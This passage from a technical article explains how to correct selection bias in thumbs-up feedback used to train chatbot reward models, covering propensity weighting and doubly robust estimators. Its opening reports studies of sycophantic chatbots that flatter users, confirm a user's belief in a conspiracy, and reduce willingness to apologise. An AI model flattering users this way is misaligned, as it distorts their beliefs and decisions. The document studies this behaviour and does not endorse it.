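Experiments in which every participant is asked for a rating remove selective response, and they show that people do like sycophantic answers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, one in which participants read a reply to an imagined dispute and one in which they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. In both, those who received sycophantic answers rated them about 9% higher for quality than the other group rated its answers, and were less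 willing to apologise or make amends. A third experiment, added when *Science* published the work (Cheng and colleagues, 2026), also found that people preferred the sycophantic replies.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a similar preference when people chose directly between chatbots. After 500 people had talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the other participants to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

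A real preference for flattery could therefore explain at least part of what happened with GPT-4o. The experiments mostly concern personal conflicts, though, and don't measure whether flattery also changes how likely users are to click.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined over 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a user's belief in an elaborate conspiracy against them, had a higher share of thumbs up than the average for all rated conversations. That share is approval among people who react, so by the formula above it could be high because of p(x), e1/e0 or both. The researchers had no ratings of alternative responses to the same users, and they warn that the mix of people giving feedback may have changed over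 time.

A standard Anthropic preference model, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, did not reproduce the strong skew that the raw thumbs ratings had suggested. Choosing the response it scored highest from up to 32 made this kind of behaviour neither much more nor much less common.

Sycophancy can also arise without feedback from users. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy at each training stage of three openly documented model families. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The study did not test training on clicks from a deployed product, so it does not rule out the thumbs signal as a cause of the GPT-4o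 episode. But an operator who finds a model flattering its users can't assume that user feedback taught it to.

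## How does inverse propensity weighting correct for selection?

The log in the running example holds 800 thumbs up and 800 thumbs down, although 80% of the responses satisfied the user. Inverse propensity weighting (IPW) corrects this by counting each click as multiple responses, to include similar responses that drew no click. Satisfied users click on one response in 100, so each thumbs-up counts as 100 responses. Dissatisfied users click on one in 25, so each thumbs-down counts as 25. The weighted totals are 80,000 satisfied and 20,000 dissatisfied responses, which match the true counts.

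### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

The statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general method in 1952, for surveys that sample some people at higher rates than others. Suppose there are N responses, and let πᵢ be the probability that the log holds the user's opinion of response i. The estimate of average satisfaction is

(1/N) × the sum of Yᵢ/πᵢ over the rated responses.

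Strief and Meeden's *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson* describes the weight 1/πᵢ in the usual way, as the number of population members that sampled member i represents.

To see why the estimator works, write the sum over all N responses, with Rᵢ = 1 for the rated ones and 0 for the rest. Only the Rᵢ are random, and the expected value of Rᵢ is πᵢ, so

E[(1/N) Σ RᵢYᵢ/πᵢ] = (1/N) Σ E[Rᵢ]Yᵢ/πᵢ

= (1/N) Σ Yᵢ.

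The estimator is therefore *unbiased*, meaning it is right on average over all the patterns of clicks that could have occurred. The proof requires every πᵢ to be correct and greater than zero. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) points out that it does not require the clicks to be independent of each other. This means users who rate in bursts do not bias the estimate.

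The overlap condition requires every πᵢ to exceed zero. A log of Love Reactions fails this condition because e0 is zero, so the log contains no examples of dissatisfaction to reweight.

Survey statisticians know the πᵢ because they choose them when they draw the sample. A recommender system that decides at random which ratings to collect also knows its propensities. When users decide what to rate, the analyst has to estimate the propensities, and the result depends on the inputs to that estimate.

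### Propensities that leave out the rating

An analyst who does not know e1 and e0 might estimate each response's propensity from what the log records about it. In the running example, the log records nothing that distinguishes one response from another, so the estimate is 1.6% for all of them. Every click gets a weight of 62.5, the weighted totals are 50,000 satisfied and 50,000 dissatisfied responses, and the correction leaves the figure at 50%.

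The usual checks would not reveal a problem, because exactly 1.6% of responses receive a click and the propensity model is therefore perfectly calibrated. A better classifier or more features would help only if they accounted for the difference in click rates between satisfied and dissatisfied users.

Weighting each rating by 1/P(R = 1 | X) estimates the average of E[Y | R = 1, X] over all responses. This equals the true average satisfaction if the rated responses are representative of all responses with the same X, as they are under MAR. For the daily and occasional users described earlier, weights of 33⅓ and 100 give the correct figure of 80%.

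*balance* (Sarig, Galili and Eilat, 2023) describes a package that Meta built for weighting surveys by recorded characteristics, and lists MAR and overlap as its two requirements. It also recounts the 1936 *Literary Digest* poll, which received about 2.4 million replies from 10 million people and wrongly predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt. The magazine's mailing lists underrepresented poorer voters, and weighting by income could have reduced that error. But research suggests that the main cause was that people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more likely to reply. If that was also true among people with the same income, weighting by income would not have removed the resulting error.

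Recommender research uses the term "MNAR" less consistently. *On the Opportunity of Causal Learning in Recommendation Systems* (2022), a survey, describes users rating the films they like as MNAR and lists propensity weighting among the remedies, but whether weighting is a remedy depends on the propensity. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) calls ratings MNAR because users choose by interest, then defines the propensity as the probability of a rating given user and item features. *Debiased Collaborative Filtering with Kernel-Based Causal Balancing* (2024) and *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) also write the estimated propensity as a function of features alone. The 2025 paper adds that an unweighted average is unbiased when ratings are MAR, but in Rubin's terms that holds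 in general only for MCAR. In such papers, "MNAR" often means only that the ratings are not a simple random sample. A weight based on features then corrects only the part of the selection that the features explain.

Some of this work tries to correct the remaining bias. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding* adjusts the propensities using a few ratings of randomly chosen items. The 2025 paper describes an earlier method that lets the true propensity differ from the estimate by up to a chosen amount and trains for the worst case within that range.

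Schnabel and colleagues allow the propensity to depend on recorded features, unrecorded ones and the rating itself. They also show how large the error is when the propensities are wrong. The estimate falls short of the truth by the average, over all cases, of

value × (1 − true propensity / assumed propensity).

In the running example, a satisfied response has a value of 1, and its propensity is assumed to be 1.6% when it is actually 1%. Dissatisfied responses have a value of 0, so they don't contribute to the shortfall. The shortfall is therefore 0.8 × (1 − 1/1.6) = 0.30, which is the entire gap between 80% and 50%.

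### A weighted training loss

The same weights can go into training. A model normally learns by minimising its total error on the rated cases. Schnabel and colleagues divide each error by the propensity of that case and minimise

the sum of errorᵢ/πᵢ over the rated cases, plus a penalty on large parameters.

By the proof above, the weighted sum equals, on average, the model's total error on all cases, rated or not. This method has been applied to matrix factorisation, where the only change existing training algorithms need is a weight on each error term.

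For a reward model with thumbs as labels, the weights 1/e1 and 1/e0 multiply the odds of a thumbs-up by e0/e1, which cancels the factor e1/e0 that selection introduced. This correction depends on using the right propensities, which differ between the plain and flattering answers from the previous section. With separate propensities for each answer, the plain answer's 80 thumbs up count for 8,000 users and its 80 thumbs down for 2,000, while the flattering answer's 240 thumbs up count for 6,000 and its 80 thumbs down for 4,000. The model then learns the true rates of 80% for the plain answer and 60% for the flattering one.

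Now suppose that the operator knows only the average click rates across both answers, each shown to 10,000 users. These are 2.29% for satisfied users and 2.67% for dissatisfied users. Weighting by these rates gives the correct average satisfaction of 70%, but it puts the plain answer at 54% and the flattering one at 78%, so the ranking is still reversed. Using a single e1 and e0 for all answers can therefore correct the average on a dashboard while the reward model still scores the wrong answer higher.

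### Two ways to estimate the propensities

Schnabel and colleagues tried two methods. The first, which they call naive Bayes, makes the propensity depend only on the rating's value r and uses Bayes' rule:

P(R = 1 | Y = r) = P(Y = r | R = 1) × P(R = 1) / P(Y = r).

The log supplies both terms in the numerator. The denominator is the share of all cases that deserve rating r, which has to come from a small random sample. In the running example, half the clicks are thumbs up, 1.6% of responses get a click, and a random sample would show about 80% satisfaction. The formula gives a click probability of 0.5 × 1.6% / 0.8 = 1% for satisfied users and 0.5 × 1.6% / 0.2 = 4% for dissatisfied ones.

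This is circular for estimating average satisfaction, because the random sample already provides that estimate and the weighted clicks reproduce it exactly, including its sampling error. The weights become useful when training a model to predict individual ratings, because a random sample too small to train on can still be used to correct a large log.

The second method, logistic regression, predicts whether a rating exists from recorded features, plus one adjustable number for each user and one for each item. It needs no random sample, but it assumes that, given these inputs, whether a rating exists doesn't depend on the rating's value or on anything unrecorded, so it is a correction for MAR data.

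### Tests on films, songs and coats

Schnabel and colleagues first tested weighting on data where they knew every rating. They took 100,000 real ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site, filled in the missing ones with a model's predictions, and adjusted the result to match a realistic distribution of stars. They then revealed about 5% of the ratings. Four- and five-star ratings were equally likely to appear, and each star below four reduced the chance to a quarter of what it was one star higher, so a one-star rating was 1/64 as likely to appear as a four-star one.

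They used the revealed ratings to judge several artificial predictors. Two of them predicted every rating correctly, except that they gave five stars to a set of films whose true ratings were lower. The table gives the average error in stars.

| Mistake | True error | Weighted estimate | Unweighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts five stars for some one-star films | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.011 |
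| Predicts five stars for some four-star films | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.173 |

The unweighted estimate ranks the predictor that makes the worse mistakes as better, because one-star ratings hardly ever appear in the revealed data. Models trained with the weighted loss predicted better than models trained without weights, even when Schnabel and colleagues replaced the true propensities with poor estimates from very small random samples. The simulation favoured the method because the chance that a rating was revealed depended only on its value, as naive Bayes assumes.

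They then turned to the two real datasets with ratings of randomly chosen items. For Yahoo! R3, they estimated the propensities with naive Bayes, setting aside 5% of the random ratings for this purpose. For Coat, they used logistic regression on features such as the shopper's age group and interest in fashion, and the coat's type and colour. The table shows the mean squared error on random ratings.

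| Method | Yahoo! R3 | Coat |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted matrix factorisation | 1.891 | 1.202 |
| Joint model of ratings and missingness (Hernández-Lobato and colleagues) | 2.175 | 1.214 |
| Weighted matrix factorisation | 0.989 | 1.093 |

Weighting cut the error by 48% on Yahoo! R3 and by 9% on Coat. Much of the Yahoo! gain came from lower predictions overall, as it did with Marlin and colleagues' model. Predicting 1.8 stars for every song, roughly the average rating of randomly chosen songs, would give a squared error of about 1.1.

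### Which propensities helped

In *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback*, Saito (2020) repeated the Yahoo! experiment with several kinds of propensity. Besides squared error, he measured how well each model ranked the songs, using nDCG@3, a score that is higher when the best songs are in the top three.

| Propensity based on | Squared error | nDCG@3 |
|---|---|---|
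| Nothing (equal weights) | 1.907 | 0.351 |
| How much the user rates | 1.712 | 0.352 |
| How often people rate the song | 1.940 | 0.351 |
| User and song together | 1.979 | 0.349 |
| Star value, assuming all five are equally common | 1.954 | 0.351 |
| Star value, with a random sample | 1.055 | 0.351 |

Only the propensities that used both the star value and a random sample brought the error close to the figure Schnabel and colleagues reported. Huang and colleagues found a similar result when they used matrix factorisation, which can pick up hidden patterns in users' behaviour, to predict which items each user would rate. Those propensities lowered the error on Yahoo! R3 only from 1.83 to 1.79, far less than star-value propensities did.

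The last column matters more for a reward model, which is used to rank responses. The best weights nearly halved the squared error but did not change the ranking score. This resembles the case of a constant e1/e0, where selection shifts every score without changing their order. Weights that depend only on the rating undo that shift, so they help little if the ranking was already as good as the data allowed.

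On the Coat dataset, Saito's unweighted model had an error of 1.109, and none of his weighted models had an error below 1.105. His unweighted model did almost as well as Schnabel and colleagues' weighted model, while Huang and colleagues' unweighted model had an error of 1.29. Differences in how researchers tuned the baseline therefore changed the error by more than the gain Schnabel and colleagues reported from weighting, so Coat is weak evidence for or against weighting.

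### Rare clicks and large weights

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one log. *The Circus Example*, a story by the statistician D. Basu, gives an extreme case in which the estimates are right on average but every one of them is absurd. A circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing one. His statistician insists on a random choice that picks Sambo, an average-sized elephant, 99% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 49. If the draw picks the huge Jumbo, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate for the herd is 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. If it picks Sambo, the estimate is barely more than Sambo's own weight.

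The usual remedy is *self-normalisation*, or the Hájek estimator, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. For the circus, it estimates the total as 50 times the weight of whichever elephant the statistician picked. In the running example, the plain estimate of satisfaction has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, because the number of thumbs up varies by about 28 between logs and each one counts for 100 responses. Self-normalisation reduces this to about 0.8 points, because if users happen to click more than expected that week, the weighted thumbs up and the sum of the weights rise together.

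Self-normalisation adds a small bias, which Schnabel and colleagues found negligible in their simulation. It usually, but not always, lowers the variance, according to *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026). *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (2021) treats the plain and self-normalised estimators as members of one family and notes that neither minimises the mean squared error. The choice makes little difference for training, since self-normalisation divides every candidate model's loss by the same number.

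Analysts often express the precision lost to unequal weights as an *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each rating. In the running example this is 100,000² / 8,500,000, or about 1,176, against 1,600 actual clicks. Sarig and colleagues note that the formula, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcome. Here the outcome completely determines the weight. With known propensities, the self-normalised estimate is slightly more precise than an estimate from a simple random sample of 1,600 ratings, which would have a standard error of 1 point.

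Much smaller propensities are a different matter. Suppose that 10,000 of the 80,000 satisfied responses go to users who click one time in ten thousand. The log will contain one click from them on average, with a weight of 10,000. If the other clicks are as expected, the plain estimate depends on how many of these rare clicks turn up:

| Rare clicks in the log | Probability | Estimated satisfaction | Effective sample size |
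|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 70% | 1,080 |
| 1 | 37% | 80% | 93 |
| 2 | 18% | 90% | 58 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 100% or more | 47 or less |

A log with no rare clicks has by far the largest effective sample size, but its estimate is ten points too low. An operator would see no large weights to indicate the error. *Biased-sample empirical likelihood weighting* (2021) notes that the standard formulas for margins of error also perform poorly when some probabilities are extremely small.

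*Clipping* limits the largest weights by replacing every propensity below some floor with the floor itself. With a floor of 0.1%, no click counts for more than 1,000 responses, and the estimates in the table become 70%, 71% and 72%. These are stable, but they average 71% instead of 80%. Raising the floor to 1 would make all weights equal and undo the correction. The error bound that Schnabel and colleagues derive has the same trade-off, and they suggest that overestimating small propensities can be worthwhile if it reduces variance more than it increases bias. Clipping reduces the weight of people who seldom react, whose underrepresentation was the reason for weighting.

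The choice of features affects variance too. Sarig and colleagues advise leaving out any that predict whether people respond but are unrelated to their answers. For a chat assistant, the hour of the day might be such a feature, if people click more in the evening but are no happier with the responses. Including it would make the weights vary more without removing any bias.

Large weights also interfere with training. In Saito's experiments on MovieLens, weighting by popularity performed worse as he included films with fewer ratings, whose relative propensities went as low as 0.0017. Huang and colleagues found that batches with very uneven weights made training unstable. Updating the user and item parameters in turn, instead of all at once, lowered the error of their combined correction on Coat from 1.14 to 1.10.

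### Neural networks that fit every example

When a model cannot fit all its examples, weighting makes it more accurate on those with high weights and less accurate on those with low weights. A large neural network may be able to fit them all, in which case the weights have no such effect.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this by training networks to tell photographs of cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one animal to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, this effect had almost disappeared. It also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise whether two sentences mean the same. Penalising large parameters or stopping training early restored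 some of the effect, but its size then depended on the strength of the penalty or when training stopped, as well as on the weights.

A reward model could have this problem, since almost every prompt and response in a log is unique and a large network could memorise which ones got a thumbs-down. The risk should be smaller if training makes only one or two passes through the data.

Later work explains the effect and offers ways around it. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, derive it from how gradient descent, the standard training procedure, behaves once a network can separate its examples. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that weights can still matter when training stops after a finite number of steps. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) replaces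 the standard loss function, under which an example's influence falls exponentially as the network becomes more confident about it. With the new loss, influence falls more slowly, so weights keep their effect. The new loss gave significantly better results on imbalanced image data.

If the operator knows e1(x) and e0(x), there is a simpler way to correct a reward model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Selection adds log(e1(x)/e0(x)) to the log-odds, so the operator can train the model without weights and subtract that term from its scores afterwards. This works as long as the unweighted model predicts the clicks accurately, which a model that has memorised its training data may not do.

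### Search results at Baidu

The largest real-world test of such corrections comes from web search. People click on results near the top of the page partly because they look there first. Researchers correct for this by weighting each click by the inverse of the probability that the user looked at that position. The log records the position, so this selection should be easier to correct than selection that depends on how satisfied users were.

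*Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) used data from the Chinese search engine Baidu, which had released 1.2 billion search sessions and experts' judgements of nearly 400,000 results. The team that released the data had found that standard corrections brought almost no benefit, but its weighting method used position propensities from a software library instead of estimating them from Baidu's user data. Hager and colleagues estimated them in four ways, and the results were broadly consistent in showing that position had a strong effect.

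They then trained language models on the clicks and compared the resulting rankings with the experts' judgements, using a score that rewards putting relevant results near the top. Weighting lowered the score from 7.25 to 6.30 for models that learned from one result at a time, and from 8.48 to 7.45 for models that learned from whole lists. A random ordering scored about 6.69, higher than the weighted model that learned from one result at a time. When they trained small models on top of fixed features, weighting made little difference and sometimes made the rankings worse.

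Yet the weighted models that learned from one result at a time predicted *clicks* better than the unweighted ones. Hager and colleagues suggest that experts and users may disagree about what is relevant. The experts also judged many results from far down the rankings, whereas the clicks came only from the top ten. Testing against expert judgements may therefore have penalised models for learning what users wanted. Hager and colleagues limit their conclusions to this dataset and did not tune the language models separately for each method. Their results still give an operator reason to test a weighted reward model against something other than held-out clicks.

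### Training on ratings that two models agree on

Saito addresses large weights and doubtful propensities by leaving weights out of the final training step. His method, asymmetric tri-training, uses three models. Two learn from the observed ratings, with or without weights, and then predict ratings for randomly chosen user-item pairs. Where their predictions nearly agree, the method treats the prediction as a real rating. The third model trains on these pseudo-ratings without weights, and the procedure repeats with new pairs.

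On Yahoo! R3, this lowered the squared error for every kind of propensity, from 1.907 to 1.452 with equal weights and from 1.055 to 1.014 with the best ones. On Coat, the squared error hardly changed in most cases but rose from 1.109 to 1.183 with equal weights. The ranking scores improved slightly on both datasets.

Saito proves an upper limit on the third model's error that contains no propensities, but one of its terms is the true error of one of the first two models, which nobody can measure without a random sample. Two models trained on the same selective ratings may make similar predictions because they share the same bias. With equal weights, the method's error was still 1.452, well above the roughly 1.1 from predicting the average random rating for every song. Avoiding the weights made the result less sensitive to bad propensity estimates, but the large improvement on Yahoo! R3 still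 required a sample of ratings of songs that users had not chosen themselves.

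## What does a doubly robust estimator add?

With inverse propensity weighting, an operator learns only from rated responses. The log also contains unrated responses and their prompts, which the operator can use by predicting what feedback the users would have given. A *doubly robust estimator* combines these predictions with weighting. When feedback is missing at random (MAR), its estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the propensities are right.

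### Filling in the missing feedback

*Imputation* replaces missing values with predictions. The operator trains an imputation model, m(X), on the rated responses, uses it to predict satisfaction for every response in the log, and averages the predictions. In the earlier example, daily users and occasional users each receive half the responses. The model predicts 90% satisfaction for daily users and 70% for occasional users, which gives the correct average of 80%.

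Imputation doesn't divide by small probabilities, so its estimates usually vary less from log to log than weighted ones. But errors in the imputation model carry over directly into the estimate, and they are likely to be largest for the kinds of responses that users seldom rate, because the model has few examples of them to learn from.

### Correcting the predictions

The rated responses show how far off the predictions are. A doubly robust estimator weights those errors by the inverse propensity and adds them to the predictions:

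(1/N) × the sum over all responses of [m(Xᵢ) + Rᵢ(Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ))/π(Xᵢ)].

An unrated response has Rᵢ = 0 and contributes only its prediction. A rated response also contributes its prediction error, weighted by 1/π to account for the errors on similar responses that nobody rated.

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) traces this form to a 1976 paper on survey sampling. *Estimation of Regression Coefficients When Some Regressors are not Always Observed* (Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao, 1994) developed such estimators for missing data, and Bang and Robins (2005) credit a 1999 paper with showing that they are doubly robust.

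Suppose the imputation model predicts the raw average, 85%, for both daily and occasional users. Daily users left 1,500 ratings, of which 1,350 were thumbs up, 75 more than the model predicts. Occasional users left 500 ratings, of which 350 were thumbs up, 75 fewer than predicted. Dividing by the correct propensities, 3% for daily users and 1% for occasional users, scales the surplus to 2,500 responses and the deficit to 7,500. The correction therefore removes 5,000 satisfied responses out of 100,000 and lowers the estimate from 85% to 80%.

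The table gives this case in its second row and three others, with the figure for daily users before the slash.

| Imputed satisfaction | Assumed propensity | Imputation alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 70% (right) | 2% / 2% (wrong) | 80% | 85% | 80% |
| 85% / 85% (wrong) | 3% / 1% (right) | 85% | 80% | 80% |
| 88% / 74% (slightly wrong) | 2.7% / 1.1% (slightly wrong) | 81% | 81.8% | 80.3% |
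| 85% / 85% (wrong) | 2% / 2% (wrong) | 85% | 85% | 85% |

### Why the errors multiply

Take all the responses that share the same X. Let μ be their true satisfaction rate, π their true propensity and π̂ the propensity the operator assumes. Under MAR, the rated responses in this group have the same satisfaction rate as the rest, so each response contributes on average

m + (π/π̂)(μ − m).

Subtracting μ leaves the bias for this group:

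(m − μ) × (1 − π/π̂).

The total bias is the average, over all responses, of the imputation model's error times the relative error of the propensity, as Dudík and colleagues prove for their setting. It is zero if either error is zero everywhere. Setting the imputation model m to zero turns the estimator into plain weighting, and the bias formula becomes the one that Schnabel and colleagues gave for wrong propensities.

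When both models are slightly wrong, the product of their errors is usually much smaller than either error. In the third row of the table, the imputation is off by −2 points for daily users and +4 for occasional users, and the relative propensity errors are about −0.11 and +0.09. The products average 0.3 points. But the relative propensity error can exceed 1 in magnitude. If the true propensity is 1% and the operator assumes 0.25%, it is −3, and the correction triples the error of imputation alone.

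The derivation treats both models as fixed in advance. Analysts approximate this with *cross-fitting*. They split the data into parts and, for each part, train the models on all the others before applying them to it. This keeps a model from looking accurate merely because it has memorised the ratings used to correct it.

Imputation can also reduce variance when the propensities are already correct. In the running example, plain weighting with the true e1 and e0 had a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, because each thumbs-up added 100 satisfied responses to the total. If the operator imputes 80% for every response, a thumbs-up adds only 0.2 × 100 = 20 and a thumbs-down subtracts 0.8 × 25 = 20, so the standard error falls to 0.8 points. A bad imputation model can raise the variance above that of weighting, but *Enhanced Doubly Robust Learning for Debiasing Post-Click Conversion Rate Estimation*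 (Guo, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows that this cannot happen if every imputed value lies between zero and twice the true value.

Dudík and colleagues tested all three estimators on nine classification datasets. They hid the correct labels, revealed only whether one randomly chosen label was right for each example, and estimated how often a given classifier would be wrong. Imputation alone, with a linear model, had a bias of 6 to 28 percentage points. Weighting and the doubly robust estimator both had biases below 1 point. The doubly robust estimator's root mean squared error was lower than weighting's on seven datasets, the same on one and slightly higher on one. The doubly robust estimator helped more when they used the estimates to train classifiers. On one dataset of handwritten digits, the trained classifier's error rate was 64% with weighting and 9% with the doubly robust estimator.

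The researchers chose at random which labels to reveal, so they knew the propensities exactly. An operator who randomises which response to show also knows the action propensity exactly, but not the response propensity.

An analyst can build the weighting into the imputation model instead of adding a separate correction term. If 1/π̂ is a predictor in an unpenalized least-squares imputation model, the fit makes the weighted errors on the rated responses add up to zero. The correction term is then zero, so the average prediction is already doubly robust. *Imputation is all you need* (2026) describes a procedure for estimating treatment effects in which the weighting also arises from least squares.

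### Two perfect models and a wrong answer

In the running example, where nothing in the log distinguishes one response from another, the best-fitting propensity is 1.6% and the best-fitting imputation is 50%. Both models match the observed data perfectly. Each of the 800 thumbs up exceeds its prediction by 0.5 and each of the 800 thumbs down falls short by 0.5, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 50%, although 80% of the responses satisfied the user.

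The proof fails here because it requires rated responses to have the same satisfaction rate as unrated ones with the same X. Imputation, weighting and the doubly robust estimator all rely on this assumption. An operator who tried all three would get 50% from each, and might take the agreement as confirmation.

Even a correct imputation model does not help. Suppose the operator knew to impute 80% for every response. Each thumbs up would exceed its prediction by 0.2 and each thumbs down would fall short by 0.8, so the differences would sum to −480. Dividing by 1.6% gives −30,000, which pulls the estimate from 80% back down to 50%. With propensities based only on recorded features, the estimator converges on the satisfaction of people who react, whatever the imputation model predicts.

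Propensities that depend on satisfaction would solve the problem. With propensities of 1% for a thumbs-up and 4% for a thumbs-down, the estimator returns 80% whether the operator imputes 50% or 80%. But it is no longer doubly robust in any useful sense, because the estimate depends entirely on having the right e1 and e0, and the operator can't get them from the log.

Recommender papers often prove double robustness without mentioning the missing-at-random (MAR) assumption. Guo and colleagues, for instance, treat each outcome as fixed and require the propensity to be correct for every user-item pair. Their theorem holds even when data are missing not at random (MNAR), but only if the propensity is the probability that this user reacts to this item given what the user thinks of it. A propensity model that uses only features generally can't estimate that probability.

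Larger models don't help in the running example either, because both models already fit as well as any network could. *Temporal Smoothness Doubly Robust Learning for Debiased Knowledge Tracing* (2026), which concerns predicting what students know, does argue that sufficiently expressive models, such as neural networks, can make the product of errors shrink quickly if their estimation errors stay under control.

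### Training the predictor and the imputer in turn

A recommender can use the same construction as a training loss. What is missing is then the model's prediction error on each unrated item. If e is that error and ê is the imputed error, each user-item pair contributes

ê + R(e − ê)/π̂.

Suppose the recommender predicts that a user will give a song four stars, and the imputation model predicts two. The imputed squared error is 4, so the song contributes 4 if the user hasn't rated it. If the user rated it one star, the actual squared error is 9, and with a propensity of 5% the song contributes 4 + (9 − 4)/0.05 = 104. Under plain propensity weighting, the song would contribute 9/0.05 = 180 if rated and nothing if unrated.

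The difficulty is that ê depends on the recommender's predictions, so it goes out of date whenever training changes them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Doubly Robust Joint Learning for Recommendation on Data Missing Not at Random*, therefore train the two models in alternation:

1. Estimate the propensities and keep them fixed.
2. Hold the recommender fixed and compute its errors on the rated items. Update the imputation model to predict those errors, giving each a weight of 1/π̂.
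3. Hold the imputation model fixed and compute the doubly robust loss over rated and unrated items. Update the recommender to reduce it.
4. Return to step 2 with the new predictions.

The weights in step 2 make rated items that resemble the unrated ones count more in training the imputation model, but only to the extent that the propensities capture why ratings are missing. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that joint learning outperformed the best existing methods on four real datasets.

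### Extreme weights and poor imputations

Joint learning divides by the propensity in both losses, so small propensities can make both models unstable. To reduce the variance, Guo and colleagues replace the imputation model's weight in step 2, 1/π̂, with (1 − π̂)/π̂². The new weight reflects how much each imputation error adds to the variance of the final estimate, so the imputation model becomes most accurate where its errors would add the most. At a propensity of 50% the two weights are the same, but at 1% the new weight is 9,900 instead of 100. Guo and colleagues also give the imputation model the same structure as the prediction model and periodically copy the prediction model's parameters into it, which made its training more stable in their experiments.

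Li, Zheng and Wu (2022), in *StableDR*, observe that a single tiny propensity can still make the bias and variance arbitrarily large. A further weakness is that the imputation model learns from rated items and then has to extrapolate to unrated ones. Their method uses the imputed values to adjust the weights instead of adding them to the estimate:

1. Train an imputation model and average its predictions over all cases, rated or not.
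2. Fit propensities under the constraint that the weighted average prediction over the *rated* cases equals that overall average.
3. Estimate the quantity of interest by self-normalised weighting with those propensities.

The example of daily and occasional users shows why this is still doubly robust. Suppose the imputation model correctly predicts 90% for daily users and 70% for occasional users, for an overall average of 80%. There are 1,500 ratings from daily users and 500 from occasional users, so their weighted average prediction can equal 80% only if each occasional user's rating counts three times as much as a daily user's, which is the correct ratio. A correct imputation model therefore corrects errors in the propensities. If the propensities were right from the start, the constraint would already hold on average, however bad the imputation. Because self-normalised weights add up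 to one, the result can't fall outside the range of the observed values.

In the running example, the imputation model predicts 50% for every response, so any set of weights satisfies the constraint. Equal weights again give an estimate of 50%. StableDR limits the effect of extreme weights, but it doesn't recover a dependence on satisfaction that neither of its models captures.

Li and colleagues train the three models in a cycle, updating the imputation model first, then the propensity model, then the recommender. The propensity model's loss has two terms, one for errors in predicting which items users rate and one that penalizes violations of the constraint. With that penalty set to zero, the method performed slightly worse than joint learning, so the constraint accounts for much of the gain.

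Other variants try to improve the two models. *Multiple Robust Learning for Recommendation* (2022) combines several candidate propensity and imputation models, and its estimate is unbiased if any one of them is accurate. *Doubly Calibrated Estimator for Recommendation on Data Missing Not At Random* (2024) adds components that calibrate both models, so that, for example, users rate about 5% of the items given a propensity of 5%. This would not change the 1.6% in the running example, which is already calibrated. Separately, *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback* (2024) points out that imputation, weighting and doubly robust methods all assume the observed ratings are correct, when some may be mistaken.

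### How the methods compare

Li and colleagues reran the main methods on Coat and Yahoo! R3, testing on ratings of randomly chosen items. The table gives their results for matrix factorisation trained with a loss suited to yes-or-no outcomes. The squared errors are not comparable with those for star ratings above. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

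| Method | Coat: squared error | Coat: AUC | Yahoo! R3: squared error | Yahoo! R3: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.243 | 0.706 | 0.250 | 0.672 |
| Weighting | 0.232 | 0.717 | 0.219 | 0.674 |
| Self-normalised weighting | 0.233 | 0.707 | 0.193 | 0.683 |
| Doubly robust, without joint learning | 0.230 | 0.713 | 0.209 | 0.687 |
| Doubly robust joint learning | 0.225 | 0.721 | 0.219 | 0.686 |
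| Joint learning with Guo and colleagues' weights | 0.225 | 0.732 | 0.217 | 0.683 |
| StableDR | 0.216 | 0.751 | 0.209 | 0.695 |

Joint learning lowered squared error by 7% on Coat and 12% on Yahoo! R3 compared with no correction. But on Yahoo! R3, plain weighting did as well as joint learning, and self-normalised weighting had a lower error than every doubly robust method, including StableDR. StableDR had the best AUC on both datasets, and AUC is more relevant than squared error to a reward model that has to rank responses.

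With a neural network in place of matrix factorisation, joint learning still had a lower squared error than no correction on Yahoo! R3, but a much higher one than self-normalised weighting. The error was 0.322 without correction, 0.245 with joint learning, 0.169 with self-normalised weighting and 0.166 with StableDR. On Coat, joint learning was slightly worse than no correction, with a squared error of 0.212 against 0.205. The AUC on Yahoo! R3 was 0.691 for StableDR and 0.690 for self-normalised weighting.

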